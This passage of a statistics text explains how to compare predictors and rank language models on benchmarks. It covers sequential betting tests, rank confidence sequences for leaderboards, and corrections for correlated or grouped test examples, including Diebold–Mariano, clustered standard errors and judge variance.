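In their main example, a one-sided test of a normal mean, the ordinary test had a power of 0.90, the predictive test 0.91 and an e-process 0.44. The predictive test needed a maximum sample about 2% larger than the ordinary test, but it usually stopped early. They report that this typically reduced the average sample size by 20% to 25% when the null hypothesis was false.

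The figure of 0.44 exaggerates how much power betting loses. In the same example, with an effect of 0.13 standard deviations and at most 510 observations, an e-process designed for exactly that effect would have a power of about 0.8. Much of the gap therefore comes from not knowing how much to bet. Holmes and Walker's method is closely related to e-processes, although they contrast the two. When the null hypothesis fully specifies the distribution of the data, Q divided by its starting value is an e-process. If Q starts at 0.0475, Ville's inequality allows rejection when Q reaches 0.95, a wealth of 20. Holmes and Walker's simulated threshold can improve slightly on this. The main advantage of their method is that it concentrates its bets on a planned final test.

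Suppose an analyst compares two predictors, A and B, each scored right or wrong, and plans a one-sided sign test on 100 disagreements. B must then win at least 59 of them, which happens 4.4% of the time if the predictors are equally accurate. The table gives the number of wins B needs for the analyst to stop at various points, with Ville's inequality setting the threshold for Q.

| Disagreements so far | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
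|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive test | cannot stop | 34 | 43 | 52 | 59 |
| Betting with λ = 0.3 | 17 | 28 | 40 | 51 | 63 |

The predictive test is more likely to detect a modest advantage by the planned end, since it needs 59 wins and betting needs 63. Betting can stop much sooner if B is far better. It can also continue past 100 disagreements if the result is still unclear, which the predictive test can't do because it has used up its permitted error by then.

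Holmes and Walker's method also requires a null distribution that the analyst knows or can simulate. The sign test has one, but when losses take many values, equal risk alone does not determine the distribution of the remaining loss differences. If the analyst simulates those differences from a normal distribution or by resampling the observed ones, the test can again fail if the sample missed rare large losses. Betting with bounded losses remains valid in that case, so it is the safer choice when such losses are plausible or when the number of examples is not known in advance.

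Holmes and Walker also describe stopping for futility, when the final test looks unlikely to reject. This can save a lot of data, but it does not establish that the predictors are equally good.

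## Ranking many models while an evaluation is running

A leaderboard of twenty models contains 190 pairs, and people often look at it before the evaluation has finished. Each pair and each look adds another chance of a false claim. In September 2026, Khosravi and Huo published a method that accounts for both. It gives each model a set of possible ranks, and with probability at least 95%, all the sets contain their models' true ranks at every look. A model's true rank is one plus the number of strictly better models, so two models tied for first both have rank 1. Khosravi and Huo call the sequence of these sets a rank confidence sequence.

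### From bets on pairs to a ranking

Each model gets a score between 0 and 1 on every question, with higher scores better, and one model "beats" another if its mean score is higher. After each question, the method takes three steps:

1. Update a betting account for every ordered pair of models. The account for "A beats B" starts at 1 and grows when A outscores B, as in the betting test for two predictors. It averages five constant stakes between 0.03 and 0.5.
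2. Go through every possible ordering of the models, including those with ties. For each one, average the wealth of all the accounts whose claims it denies. If the average reaches 20, eliminate that ordering permanently.
3. Report only what all the surviving orderings agree on.

Three models have 13 possible orderings, counting ties. Suppose the account for "A beats C" holds 150, the one for "A beats B" holds 85, the one for "B beats C" holds 10, and the other three hold almost nothing.

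| Ordering, best first | Claims it denies | Average wealth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B beats A, C beats A, C beats B | 0 | survives |
| A, C, B | B beats A, C beats A, B beats C | 3.3 | survives |
| A, then B and C tied | B beats A, C beats A, B beats C, C beats B | 2.5 | survives |
| A and B tied, then C | A beats B, B beats A, C beats A, C beats B | 21.3 | eliminated |
| B, A, C | A beats B, C beats A, C beats B | 28.3 | eliminated |

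The other eight orderings have averages of at least 40, so they are ruled out too. The three remaining orderings all put A first, so the analyst can report that A beats B and C and has rank 1. B and C could be tied or either could be ahead, so each could have rank 2 or 3.

Testing 13 orderings needs no further correction, because only one of them is true. The probability of ever eliminating that one is at most 5%, and as long as it has not been eliminated, anything that holds in all the remaining orderings is true.

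A Bonferroni correction over the six accounts would require a wealth of 120, so it would not certify that A beats B. The more general procedure that Hartog and Lei (2026) study in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* would not certify it either. It requires an average wealth of at least 20 for every set of claims that includes "A beats B", and the set of all the claims except "A beats C" averages only 19. Khosravi and Huo can ignore this set because no ordering makes exactly those five claims false. If A does not beat B and B does not beat C, then A cannot beat C.

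The gain over Bonferroni was modest in simulations, with about 7% more certified pairs after 500 questions and at most 3% more after 4,000. Checking every ordering is practical only up to about eight models, which have 545,835 possible orderings. For larger leaderboards, the paper mostly uses a shortcut that never certifies fewer pairs than Bonferroni and rarely certifies many more.

### Why the method averages and does not multiply

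Multiplying the accounts would make evidence build up faster. The product would be a valid measure of evidence if each account used its own questions, because the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values. On a leaderboard, the accounts share questions, so this argument does not apply.

Suppose that C is an exact copy of B, and that A is as accurate as both. Where A and B disagree, each is equally likely to be right. With a stake of 0.5, each such question multiplies the accounts for "A beats B" and "A beats C" both by 1.5 or both by 0.5, an expected factor of 1 for each account. The product of the two accounts is multiplied by 2.25 or 0.25, an expected factor of 1.25. After 20 disagreements, the product's expected value is about 87, even though A is no better than B or C. The product reaches 20 once each account reaches about 4.5, and the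 probability that this ever happens is between 15% and 22%.

The average of the accounts, by contrast, has an expected value of at most 1 however strongly the accounts depend on each other, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. The analyst must average the accounts' values at the same moment. Averaging each account's highest past value is not safe in general, although Hartog and Lei prove an approximate guarantee for it at small error levels when the accounts are independent.

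### Shuffling a fixed benchmark

The method works for questions drawn independently from a population, but Khosravi and Huo's main version treats the benchmark as fixed. Each model's score on each question is then a fixed number, and only the order in which the evaluator reveals the questions is random. The evaluator shuffles them once, in advance, and uses the same order for every model.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and after 600 of them B is ahead of A by 30 correct answers. If B does not beat A on the whole benchmark, A must be ahead by at least 30 on the remaining 400. B's score minus A's on the next question then has an expected value of at most −30/400, or −0.075. The gambler can therefore bet that the difference is higher than −0.075 instead of higher than zero. Even a question on which the models score the same adds to the evidence for B, because it leaves A one fewer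 question on which to catch up.

The evaluator can guarantee the method's main assumption by shuffling the questions, whereas nobody can guarantee that benchmark questions are a random sample of those users will ask. However, the result applies only to this benchmark. A model that leads by one question out of 14,042 is "truly" better in this sense, even though such a lead is almost no evidence that it would do better on new questions.

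### Simulated ties and a real leaderboard

Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 questions to measure the effect of checking results repeatedly. They ran the simulation 5,000 times and checked the results 200 times in each run. They compared their method with fixed-sample rank sets, which apply Holm's correction to all the pairwise tests and then count how many models are significantly better or worse than each one.

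| Simulated models | Fixed-sample, McNemar | Fixed-sample, paired z-test | Rank confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six tied | 30% | 51% | 1.6% |
| Two tied pairs | 9.7% | 18% | 0.3% |
| Near ties, some gaps of 0.4 points | 4.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |

The figures are the percentages of runs with at least one false claim. With all six models tied and a single planned look, the fixed-sample sets produced false claims in only 3.3% and 3.6% of runs, so the repeated looks caused the problem.

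They also used the recorded answers of 395 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on six public benchmarks. For each benchmark, they drew 50 random orders of the questions and checked the results after every 1% of the questions. The next table shows the percentage of model pairs certified in the right direction, among those whose scores differ on the whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions | Top 20 models, halfway | Top 20 models, end | All 395 models, halfway |
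|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 50% | 99% | 86% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 49% | 96% | 77% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 22% | 96% | 78% |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 17% | 82% | 55% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 2% | 85% | 26% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 0% | 82% | 48% |

Halfway through MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a typical top-twenty model could still have any of about ten ranks. Halfway through ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the method had certified almost nothing about the top twenty. Nearly all of those models have different final scores, so the uncertainty came from too little evidence rather than from ties.

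An evaluator can save work by retiring a model (asking it no more questions) as soon as its status is clear. The retired model's accounts keep their current values, which is the same as placing no further bets. Deciding which of the 395 models are in the top three on MMLU took 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most models were far from third place and retired early. Among only the top twenty models, the same task took 31% of their full evaluation but fewer answers, about 87,000 compared with 340,000. On the four smaller benchmarks, two to nine models near the boundary were typically still undecided at the end.

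Allowing repeated looks reduces power somewhat. In simulations with one planned look after 2,000 questions, the fixed-sample sets certified an average of 12.98 of 13 true differences, while the rank confidence sequence certified 12.79. With near ties, the averages were 11.97 and 11.62 of 15. After 2,000 questions, both methods had found nearly every difference large enough to detect, so these results do not show how many extra questions the rank confidence sequence needs.

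On the real data, fixed-sample methods led the new method by up to eight percentage points a quarter of the way through the evaluation. At halfway, the new method matched or beat the strongest of them on five of the six benchmarks and trailed by four points on TruthfulQA. Khosravi and Huo consider comparisons fair up to this point. But the fixed-sample methods treat the questions as a sample from a larger population, and at the halfway point this makes their standard errors about 40% too large for predicting the final scores. Correcting for this would probably have kept them ahead.

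TruthfulQA also gives partial credit, and there the fixed-sample sets based on McNemar's test produced a false claim in all 50 orders, because that test counts wins instead of comparing mean scores.

### What an uncertified pair means

If two models are exactly tied, then with probability at least 95% the method never certifies either as better, however long the evaluation runs. But it may also never certify a model that is better. Suppose two models disagree on 20% of questions, their accuracies differ by 0.2 points, and the questions are drawn from a population. Even the smallest default stake is then too large, so the wealth for the true claim tends to zero and the pair may remain unresolved forever.

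Khosravi and Huo also group models into tiers, and readers could easily misread a shared tier as a tie. A model is below tier 1 only if the method has certified another model as better, so tier 1 includes every model about which it has certified nothing. For example, if the method has certified only that A beats B among models A, B and C, then A and C share tier 1, even though C could be the worst of the three.

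### Looking only for the best models

Averaging dilutes the evidence when only a few accounts hold strong evidence. An ordering of 15 models contradicts at least 105 claims. If one of the accounts for those claims holds 1,000 and the rest are empty, the average is below 10 and the ordering is not rejected. *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) avoids this dilution when the goal is only to find the top K models.

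The method keeps a betting account for each possible top-K set. Before each question, it uses the earlier scores to find models outside the set that seem better than some inside it, and bets that they will outscore those models. Suppose the candidate set is A and C, and the average scores so far are 0.80 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.49 for C. The next bet is that B will outscore C. To find the top five of 15 models, the method needed 41% to 47% fewer questions on average than rank confidence sequences. Its guarantee assumes i.i.d. questions, and it may never stop if the fifth and sixth models are tied.

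The sequential model confidence sets of Arnold and colleagues certify even less, namely which models may be the best. For each model, they average the evidence that others are better, correct for the number of models, and exclude the model if the result is large enough. They developed the method mainly for forecasters whose skill can change, so "best" has three possible meanings:

- no worse than any rival on every occasion so far;
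- no worse on average at every point so far;
- no worse on average up to now.

The three meanings of "best" coincide for fixed predictors and i.i.d. examples, but may differ otherwise. Under the first two, a forecaster that has fallen behind can never become best again. Under the last, a forecaster can return to the set after being excluded, as some methods for predicting wind gusts did in one case study.

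As with fixed-sample model confidence sets, forecasters that are tied for best should all remain in the set, but remaining in the set together is not evidence that forecasters are tied. In one simulation with 49 forecasters, about ten remained after 1,000 observations under the second meaning, although only one was best.

### Repeated runs and a margin

A language model may answer differently on another run, and a fixed table of scores doesn't reflect this. In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) run the whole benchmark repeatedly and compare the models' expected scores. Their claims have the form "A beats B by more than τ", where τ is a margin fixed in advance.

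When a benchmark is run repeatedly, a gambler could learn from the first run which questions tend to favour A and profit by betting only on those, like the gambler in the previous section who bet only on Sundays. Gao and colleagues therefore make the stake on each block of questions proportional to the block's share of the benchmark. A block contains questions whose scores may depend on each other, such as the turns of one conversation.

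They simulated ten models on 100 questions, with up to 100 runs of the benchmark. An earlier betting method that treats questions as i.i.d. made a false claim in 0.6% of trials when its assumptions held, but in 57% when different models did better on different questions. The new method made no false claims in either case. But it assumes that the runs are independent, and using different random seeds does not ensure this if, for example, the runs share a cache of earlier answers.

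On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they compared ten open models and certified 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs, with a margin of zero. After 20 runs, they still had not resolved the order of three models. Granite-4.1-8B beat Phi-4 by 0.7 percentage points, but this result was no longer certified when they raised the margin to 1 point.

Gao and colleagues call a pair "unresolved" if they can certify neither direction, and the word is still accurate when the margin is positive. To show that a gap is smaller than 1 point, the analyst would need two one-sided tests. Gao and colleagues consider only margins of zero or more, but their bets would also work with a margin of −1 point. If the analyst planned these tests in advance and certified both directions for a pair, the two models would be equivalent to within 1 point on that benchmark.

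## When test examples are dependent or their distribution changes

Distribution-free tests don't assume a particular shape for the distribution of loss differences, but most assume that the examples are independent. Consecutive days of weather are not independent, nor are ten questions about one passage. If neighbouring examples tend to favour the same predictor, the sample contains less information than the same number of independent examples would, and the usual standard error is too small. The analyst will then too often find differences that do not exist, or declare predictors equivalent when they are not.

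### Correlation between neighbouring examples

In 1971, Gastwirth and Rubin calculated how often one-sample tests reject a true null hypothesis when consecutive observations have a correlation of 0.4. At a nominal level of 5%, the rate was 14% for the t-test, 14% for the Wilcoxon test and 11% for the sign test. These figures match large-sample formulas for one-sided tests on normal data. For two-sided tests, the same formulas give 20%, 19% and 15%.

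To see where the extra rejections come from, let σ² be the variance of D, and suppose that differences k places apart have correlation φᵏ. The variance of a sum includes the covariance of every pair twice, so for large n

Var(D̄) ≈ (σ²/n) × [1 + 2(φ + φ² + φ³ + …)] = (σ²/n) × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

The t-test uses only σ²/n. At φ = 0.3 the factor it omits is 1.86, so the true standard error is 1.36 times the estimated one. The t statistic then falls outside ±1.96 about 15% of the time when the risks are equal. A larger sample does not reduce this rate, because the factor does not depend on n. The sign-flip test has the same problem, because flipping signs one at a time treats the differences as independent.

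Dependence affects the sign test less on normal data because the signs of two normal variables are less correlated than the variables themselves. If the values have a correlation of 0.4, their signs have a correlation of only 0.26. But if one predictor tends to win many examples in a row by widely varying margins, the signs can be more correlated than the differences.

Shuffling the examples hides their correlation but doesn't remove its effect, because the average is the same in any order. It helps only when the claim is about a fixed set of examples, as in Khosravi and Huo's benchmark rankings.

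### Questions that come in groups

Suppose the examples come in groups of m, and two differences from the same group have correlation ρ. The sum of one group's differences has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², so the variance of the average grows by the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the hundred invented examples came in groups of ten with ρ = 0.5, the factor would be 5.5. The standard error would rise from 0.020 to 0.047, and t would fall from 2.68 to about 1.14. An analyst who ignored the groups would reject a true hypothesis of equal risk about 40% of the time.

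Ignoring the groups also makes the equivalence test declare equivalence too often. The 90% interval for these data was 0.02 to 0.09, which showed equivalence within a margin of 0.10. With ten groups and the larger standard error, the interval becomes −0.03 to 0.14, which extends past the margin, so the test no longer establishes equivalence. If the true difference were exactly 0.10, the uncorrected test would declare equivalence about 24% of the time instead of 5%.

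Even a small correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. In Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro, accounting for the grouping of questions by subject raised the number of questions needed to compare one pair of models about thirtyfold. With roughly 860 questions per subject, a within-subject correlation of only 0.035 would be enough to produce that increase.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for grouped data. For a paired comparison, the analyst adds up the deviations D − D̄ within each group, squares each group's total, and adds the squares:

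SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over groups [Σ within group (D − D̄)]² )

The clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one when the differences within a group are unrelated, and each group counts as one observation when they are identical. The next table gives Miller's ratios of clustered to ordinary standard error for Anthropic models on three tests.

| Test | What forms a group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
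| DROP | about 16 questions on one passage | 3.05 |
| MGSM | one mathematics problem in ten languages | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | about three questions on one passage | 1.10 |

These ratios are for a single model's score. A comparison of two models depends on the correlation between loss differences. This correlation may be weaker, because a passage that is equally hard for both models raises both losses, and the increase cancels out when one loss is subtracted from the other. The increase does not cancel out if the passage suits one model better.

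### Flipping whole groups

To apply the sign-flip test to grouped examples, the analyst flips the signs of all the differences in a group together, which is the same as applying the ordinary test to the group totals. The test is exact if swapping the labels A and B throughout any one group would not change the probabilities. The differences within a group can depend on each other in any way.

*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to compare seven language models on 136 software-deployment tasks. The tasks fall into 14 families, such as writing configuration files from scratch or repairing failed builds, and tasks in the same family share much of their structure. Fourteen families allow 2¹⁴ = 16,384 sign patterns, few enough to list in full.

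Gemini-3.6-Flash completed 75.0% of the tasks and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite completed 52.9%. Only 24 of the patterns gave a difference at least this large, so p = 0.0015. This is significant even after a Bonferroni correction for all 21 pairs of models, which requires p to be at most 0.0024. Claude-Sonnet-5 completed 72.8%, and comparing it with Gemini-3.6-Flash gave p = 0.59, which does not show that the two are equally good.

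The number of groups limits how small the p-value can be. Five groups, like five single examples, can never give a significant result in a two-sided 5% test, however many examples each group contains. Very unequal group sizes are also a problem, because a few groups can dominate the total. In FDE-Bench, for example, families range from 3 to 18 tasks.

### Too few groups

Clustered standard errors also need enough groups, because they estimate the variation between groups from the groups in the sample. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used GSM-Symbolic to measure the effect of having few groups. GSM-Symbolic generates many variants of each school mathematics problem by filling in a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, varying the number of templates they came from, and scored one small language model on them. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval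 contained the model's score on the whole collection. The last column is for a bootstrap that resamples whole templates.

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of score (points) | Coverage, ignoring templates | Coverage, resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

Variants of the same template had a correlation of about 0.74, so a tenth variant added very little information. Resampling templates helped a lot, but ten templates were still too few.

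With fewer groups, correcting for the grouping can give worse coverage than ignoring it. Qiu also drew sets of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which covers 12 code repositories. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, ignoring the grouping gave 83% coverage. Resampling repositories gave 0%, because every resample contained the same repository, so the interval had no width. Ignoring the grouping was tolerable here only because the correlation within repositories was small, typically about 0.03.

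An analyst cannot tell from a sample of one or two groups how much groups differ, so the estimate has to come from other data. Qiu estimated ρ from other questions, or from other models' published results, and widened the ordinary interval by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For ordinary accuracy, this brought coverage on the concentrated sets to between 93% and 98%. Coverage was lower when the score was the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, at only 76% with ten templates. To compare two predictors, an analyst would need earlier results for both, or for similar pairs, because the relevant ρ is the correlation between loss differences.

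### One judge for every example

Scoring can also make examples depend on each other. If one language model grades every answer, a quirk of that judge affects the whole test set, which is then in effect a single group. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates the size of this problem. In two applications, one on the safety of text and one on its ideology, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that allowed for the choice of judge and prompt.

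In the safety application, differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average, and disagreements about particular answers for another 16.7%. Adding examples does not reduce the variance from the first source. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, intervals based on one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 matches but only 78% with 2,000. With more matches, the intervals narrowed around that one judge's average, while Messing's target was the average over several judges and prompts.

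The range of 53% to 70% does not carry over directly to comparisons between predictors. A judge's leniency cancels out of D if it is the same for both predictors, but a preference for one predictor's style does not, and Messing's model omits this interaction between judge and predictor. The remedy in either case is to use several judges and prompts. In the safety application, using three of each would roughly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost.

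### The Diebold–Mariano test

Economists have long compared forecasts of quantities such as monthly inflation, whose errors tend to persist. Their standard tool comes from Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*. The null hypothesis is again E[D] = 0, for any loss function, and the statistic is

DM = D̄ / √(ω̂²/n)

where ω̂² estimates the long-run variance

ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …)

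Here γₖ is the covariance between loss differences k periods apart, and γ₀ is their variance. If the differences are independent, ω² equals γ₀ and DM is essentially the paired t statistic. With the first-order correlation described above, ω² is σ²(1 + φ)/(1 − φ). When the risks are equal and n is large, DM is approximately standard normal.

Estimating ω² is the difficult part. The sample covariances at all distances always sum to zero, because the deviations from the sample mean do. Analysts therefore use only the covariances at short distances and give less weight to those at longer distances within that range. A common choice is to weight the covariance at distance k by (M − k)/M for k below a span of M periods, so M = 4 gives weights of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 at distances 1, 2 and 3. Increasing M captures more of any lasting correlation but makes the estimate noisier.

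Some correlation between forecast errors is unavoidable, even with the best possible forecasts. Forecasts made every quarter for a year ahead overlap, so one surprise affects the errors of four of them. For such forecasts made k periods ahead, errors can be correlated up to k − 1 periods apart, but no further.

Diebold and Mariano also apply the sign and signed-rank tests to the loss differences, which gives exact tests for small samples. These again need independence, and they test for balanced signs and symmetry, respectively, instead of equal risk. If differences at least k periods apart are independent, the analyst can split the series into k subsets by taking every kth difference. Testing each subset at level α/k and rejecting if any test rejects keeps the overall error rate at α or below. The split leaves little power in a short series. With 44 quarters and k = 4, each subset has 11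 differences, and the sign test rejects only if one forecaster has the lower loss in at least 10 of the 11 quarters in some subset.

*Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) gives covariance stationarity as the key assumption of the main test. The mean and variance of D must stay constant over time, and the covariance between two differences must depend only on how far apart they are. The separate losses may drift if the drift is common to both forecasters and cancels out. Diebold advises plotting the differences and testing them for trends and sudden breaks. These checks are useful, but a non-significant result does not prove stationarity, just as a non-significant DM statistic does not prove equal accuracy.

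The statistic also breaks down when two models make almost identical forecasts, because its numerator and denominator both approach zero. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, avoid this by adding a random perturbation to each of the numerator and denominator.

### When correlation lasts too long

The long-run variance can correct for correlation that fades quickly compared with the length of the series. Coroneo and Iacone (2025), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, simulated correlation that fades more slowly, comparing a forecast that used a persistent variable x with a constant forecast. The table shows how often a nominal 5% test rejected with 100 periods, where φ is the correlation between successive values of x.

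| φ | Equal risk, M = 4 | Unequal risk, M = 4 | Equal risk, M = 100 | Unequal risk, M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100% | 5% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 87% | 5% | 63% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 34% | 7% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 76% | 76% | 44% | 44% |

At φ = 0.9, the test rejected more often when the risks were equal than when they differed, so a rejection was no evidence of a difference. A longer span reduced false rejections but also reduced power.

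Power fell partly because a larger φ made the loss differences more variable as well as more dependent. The gap in risk was the same in every row, but the variance of the differences at φ = 0.9 is about 16 times what it is at φ = 0. Even if differences with that variance were independent, the power would be only about 18%.

Coroneo and Iacone found the same difficulty in real forecasts of euro-area inflation over 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020. They compared a simple model, which predicts inflation from its recent value, with a ten-year rolling average. For forecasts two quarters ahead, the model's mean squared error was 0.35 and the rolling average's was 1.02. The difference was still not significant at 5% with spans of 6 or 44 quarters. It was significant with spans of 2 and 3, but they discarded those results because short spans produce so many false rejections.

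The rolling average was too high for years at a time, so its large errors came in long runs. Successive loss differences had a correlation of 0.83, so by the first-order formula the 44 quarters contain about as much information as four independent ones. It can therefore be harder to show an improvement over a crude benchmark than over a good forecast whose errors do not persist. It would be a serious mistake to read the non-significant result here as evidence that the two forecasts are equally accurate.

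Choe and Ramdas's betting method is an alternative when the losses are bounded. It does not require independence, but its conclusions concern the average over the periods already observed.

### Why two forecasts are rarely equal on every occasion

A stricter form of equality is that neither forecast has the lower expected loss on any occasion, given everything known at the time. Giacomini and White introduced a popular test of this hypothesis in 2006. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, show that the hypothesis can hardly ever be true. For an outcome y, forecasts f₁ and f₂, and squared error,

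(y − f₁)² − (y − f₂)² = (f₂ − f₁)(2y − f₁ − f₂)

If the forecasts differ, the expected value of this is zero only when the expected outcome is exactly halfway between them. Suppose one forecaster predicts 2% inflation and the other 3%. Expected inflation would have to be 2.5%, and if the second forecast changed to 4%, it would have to be 3%. There is no reason for expected inflation to follow the midpoint, especially when the forecasts contain errors from estimating a model on past data. Failing to reject this kind of equality therefore mostly reflects a lack of power.

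Equality on average is much easier to satisfy. In one of Zhu and Timmermann's examples, the outcome is a constant c plus independent noise with variance 1. One forecast is the mean of the last m outcomes, and the other is always zero. With c = 1/√m, the two have equal risk, but the running mean is better when it is within c of the true constant and worse when it is further away.

Giacomini and White's statistic needs no correction for correlation if their strict hypothesis holds, but it can fail badly when the forecasts are equally accurate only on average. With m = 3, 100 periods and strongly skewed noise, Zhu and Timmermann found that a nominal 5% version of the test rejected 26% of the time. The Diebold–Mariano test rejected 20% of the time. Skewness accounts for some of the excess rejections in both tests, as it does in the ordinary t-test.

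One recommended approach is to divide the series into a few long blocks and apply a t-test to the block averages. If the blocks are long enough, their averages are nearly independent, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate the long-run variance. With two blocks, this test rejected 6% of the time. With even more skewed noise, it rejected 12% of the time, compared with 46% for the Diebold–Mariano test.

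Using only two blocks greatly reduces power, because the threshold for t is then 12.7. If an ordinary test would detect an effect with a power of 0.8, this test would detect it with a power of only about 0.18. Ten blocks would raise the power to about 0.7, but shorter blocks are more likely to be correlated.

### Changes over time

The average difference can be zero even when A is better in some periods and B in others, as the section on testing after every example explained. If A has the lower risk from October to March and B from April to September, someone who needs a predictor for January should choose A, even if their average risks over the year are equal.

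If the analyst knows what might cause such a change, the simplest check is to compare the predictors separately in each relevant period. Diebold suggests regressing D on a business-cycle indicator, with standard errors that allow for correlation. If the timing is unknown, the analyst can calculate the DM statistic in successive windows. With ten windows, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005, and each window has only a tenth of the data. *Forecast Evaluation Tests* (Smetanina, 2018) instead estimates how the mean and variance of D change over time, and ranks the forecasts using those estimates.

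To claim that two predictors were equivalent throughout, the analyst can run an equivalence test in every window and require all of them to pass. Because all must pass, each test can use the 5% level without correction, as when testing every pair of several predictors. But each window then needs enough data for its own test. The earlier example required about 4,300 questions for a margin of 2 points, so twelve monthly windows would need more than 50,000 in total.

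### A verdict does not transfer to a new population

Models with equal averages can also differ on particular kinds of task. In Ding and colleagues' evaluation, GPT-5.6-Terra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each completed 95 of the 136 tasks. Terra completed more of the tasks that required a new configuration (59.1% to 50.0%), while DeepSeek completed more of the repairs (88.6% to 80.0%). Each gap is only six tasks and may be due to chance, but the overall tie doesn't show that the two models would work equally well for a team that mostly writes new configurations.

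If the new population differs only in its mix of tasks, the analyst can reweight the results. For a team whose tasks are 90% new configurations, the estimates become 61.2% for Terra and 53.9% for DeepSeek. These estimates are less precise because they depend mainly on the 66 new-configuration tasks. The original test data also cannot confirm that only the mix differs.

For bounded losses, we can calculate how far an equivalence claim might fail. Suppose that D lies between −1 and 1, and that a fraction ε of new examples comes from an unknown source while the rest come from the original population. If the original risk difference is within Δ of zero, the new one is within

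(1 − ε)Δ + ε

With Δ = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, this is 0.069. So if one new example in twenty is of an unfamiliar kind, equivalence established within 2 points is guaranteed only within about 7 points. A larger test set from the original population can reduce the first term but not the second.

### Violations and remedies

The percentages below are false rejection rates for nominal two-sided 5% tests in large samples. Those for the sign and Wilcoxon tests assume normal data.

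| Violation | t-test and sign-flip test | Sign and Wilcoxon tests | Betting tests for i.i.d. examples | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring differences have correlation 0.3 | 15% | 12% and 15% | Error guarantee can fail | Diebold–Mariano test, applied to D or to its signs; long blocks |
| Groups of ten with correlation 0.5 | 40% | Too many, depending on the correlation of signs or ranks | Error guarantee can fail | Clustered standard errors; flip whole groups; bet once per group |
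| One judge scores everything | Judge's bias looks like a difference | Same | Same | Several judges and prompts |
| Correlation lasts for much of the series | Many false rejections, even after a Diebold–Mariano correction | Many false rejections | Error guarantee can fail | Longer series; a few long blocks; Choe and Ramdas's method for bounded losses |
| Risk difference changes over time | Average hides the change | Overall win rate or ranking hides it | Result may reflect only some periods | Separate tests for each period, with a correction |
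| New population | Result may not apply | Same | Same | Reweight known types of example; test on new data |

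## From two trained predictors to the methods that trained them

Most of the tests so far compare predictors whose parameters are fixed, but researchers often want to know whether one training method tends to produce better predictors than another. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) gives an example of each case. A company that makes instruments for classifying blood cells needs one good predictor to build into every instrument. A company whose email program learns to recognise each user's junk mail needs a good training method, because the program will train a new predictor for every user.

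Luo and Barber point out that papers often treat the two questions as interchangeable. A researcher who proposes a new method and tests it on one held-out set implicitly claims that the method would also do better on other data sets, but the test compares only two predictors.

### Why more test examples do not help

Suppose we train methods A and B on J separate training samples, with S random seeds for each. A seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data. We then average the loss differences over n shared test examples. Ignoring interactions, the variance of this average is

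σ²_sample / J + σ²_seed / (JS) + σ²_test / n

The three variances describe how much the difference between A and B varies with the training sample, the seed and the test example. With one training run per method, J and S are both 1. Ten thousand test examples then make the last term small but leave the first two unchanged. Those two terms cannot be estimated from the test results, because all ten thousand loss differences come from the same two predictors.

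Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, analysed 1,000 small image classifiers that other researchers had trained in the same way from different seeds. The classifiers' accuracies on 10,000 test images had a mean of 48.7% and a standard deviation of 1.36 percentage points, so the difference between two randomly chosen runs has a standard deviation of 1.9 points. A paired test on the images would give this difference a standard error of only about 0.46 points. If the accuracies were normally distributed, about 64% of pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level.

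Those rejections would be correct about the two predictors, but they would not show that one training method is better, because the same method trained both. Similarly, an equivalence test might correctly find that two predictors have nearly the same risk even when the methods that trained them differ by several points in average risk.

Variation between runs also depends heavily on the task. Across 25 separately trained versions of the language model BERT, Knopov and Shvai found standard deviations of 0.2 points on one language task, 0.5 on another and 6.1 on a third.

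### Cross-validation folds are not independent

An analyst with one data set can use cross-validation to try to measure the variation from training. Tenfold cross-validation gives ten differences between the methods. The t-test and the Wilcoxon test both assume that these differences are independent, but any two of the training sets share eight-ninths of their examples, so a few unusual examples can influence nearly all the results. With repeated random splits, the test sets overlap too.

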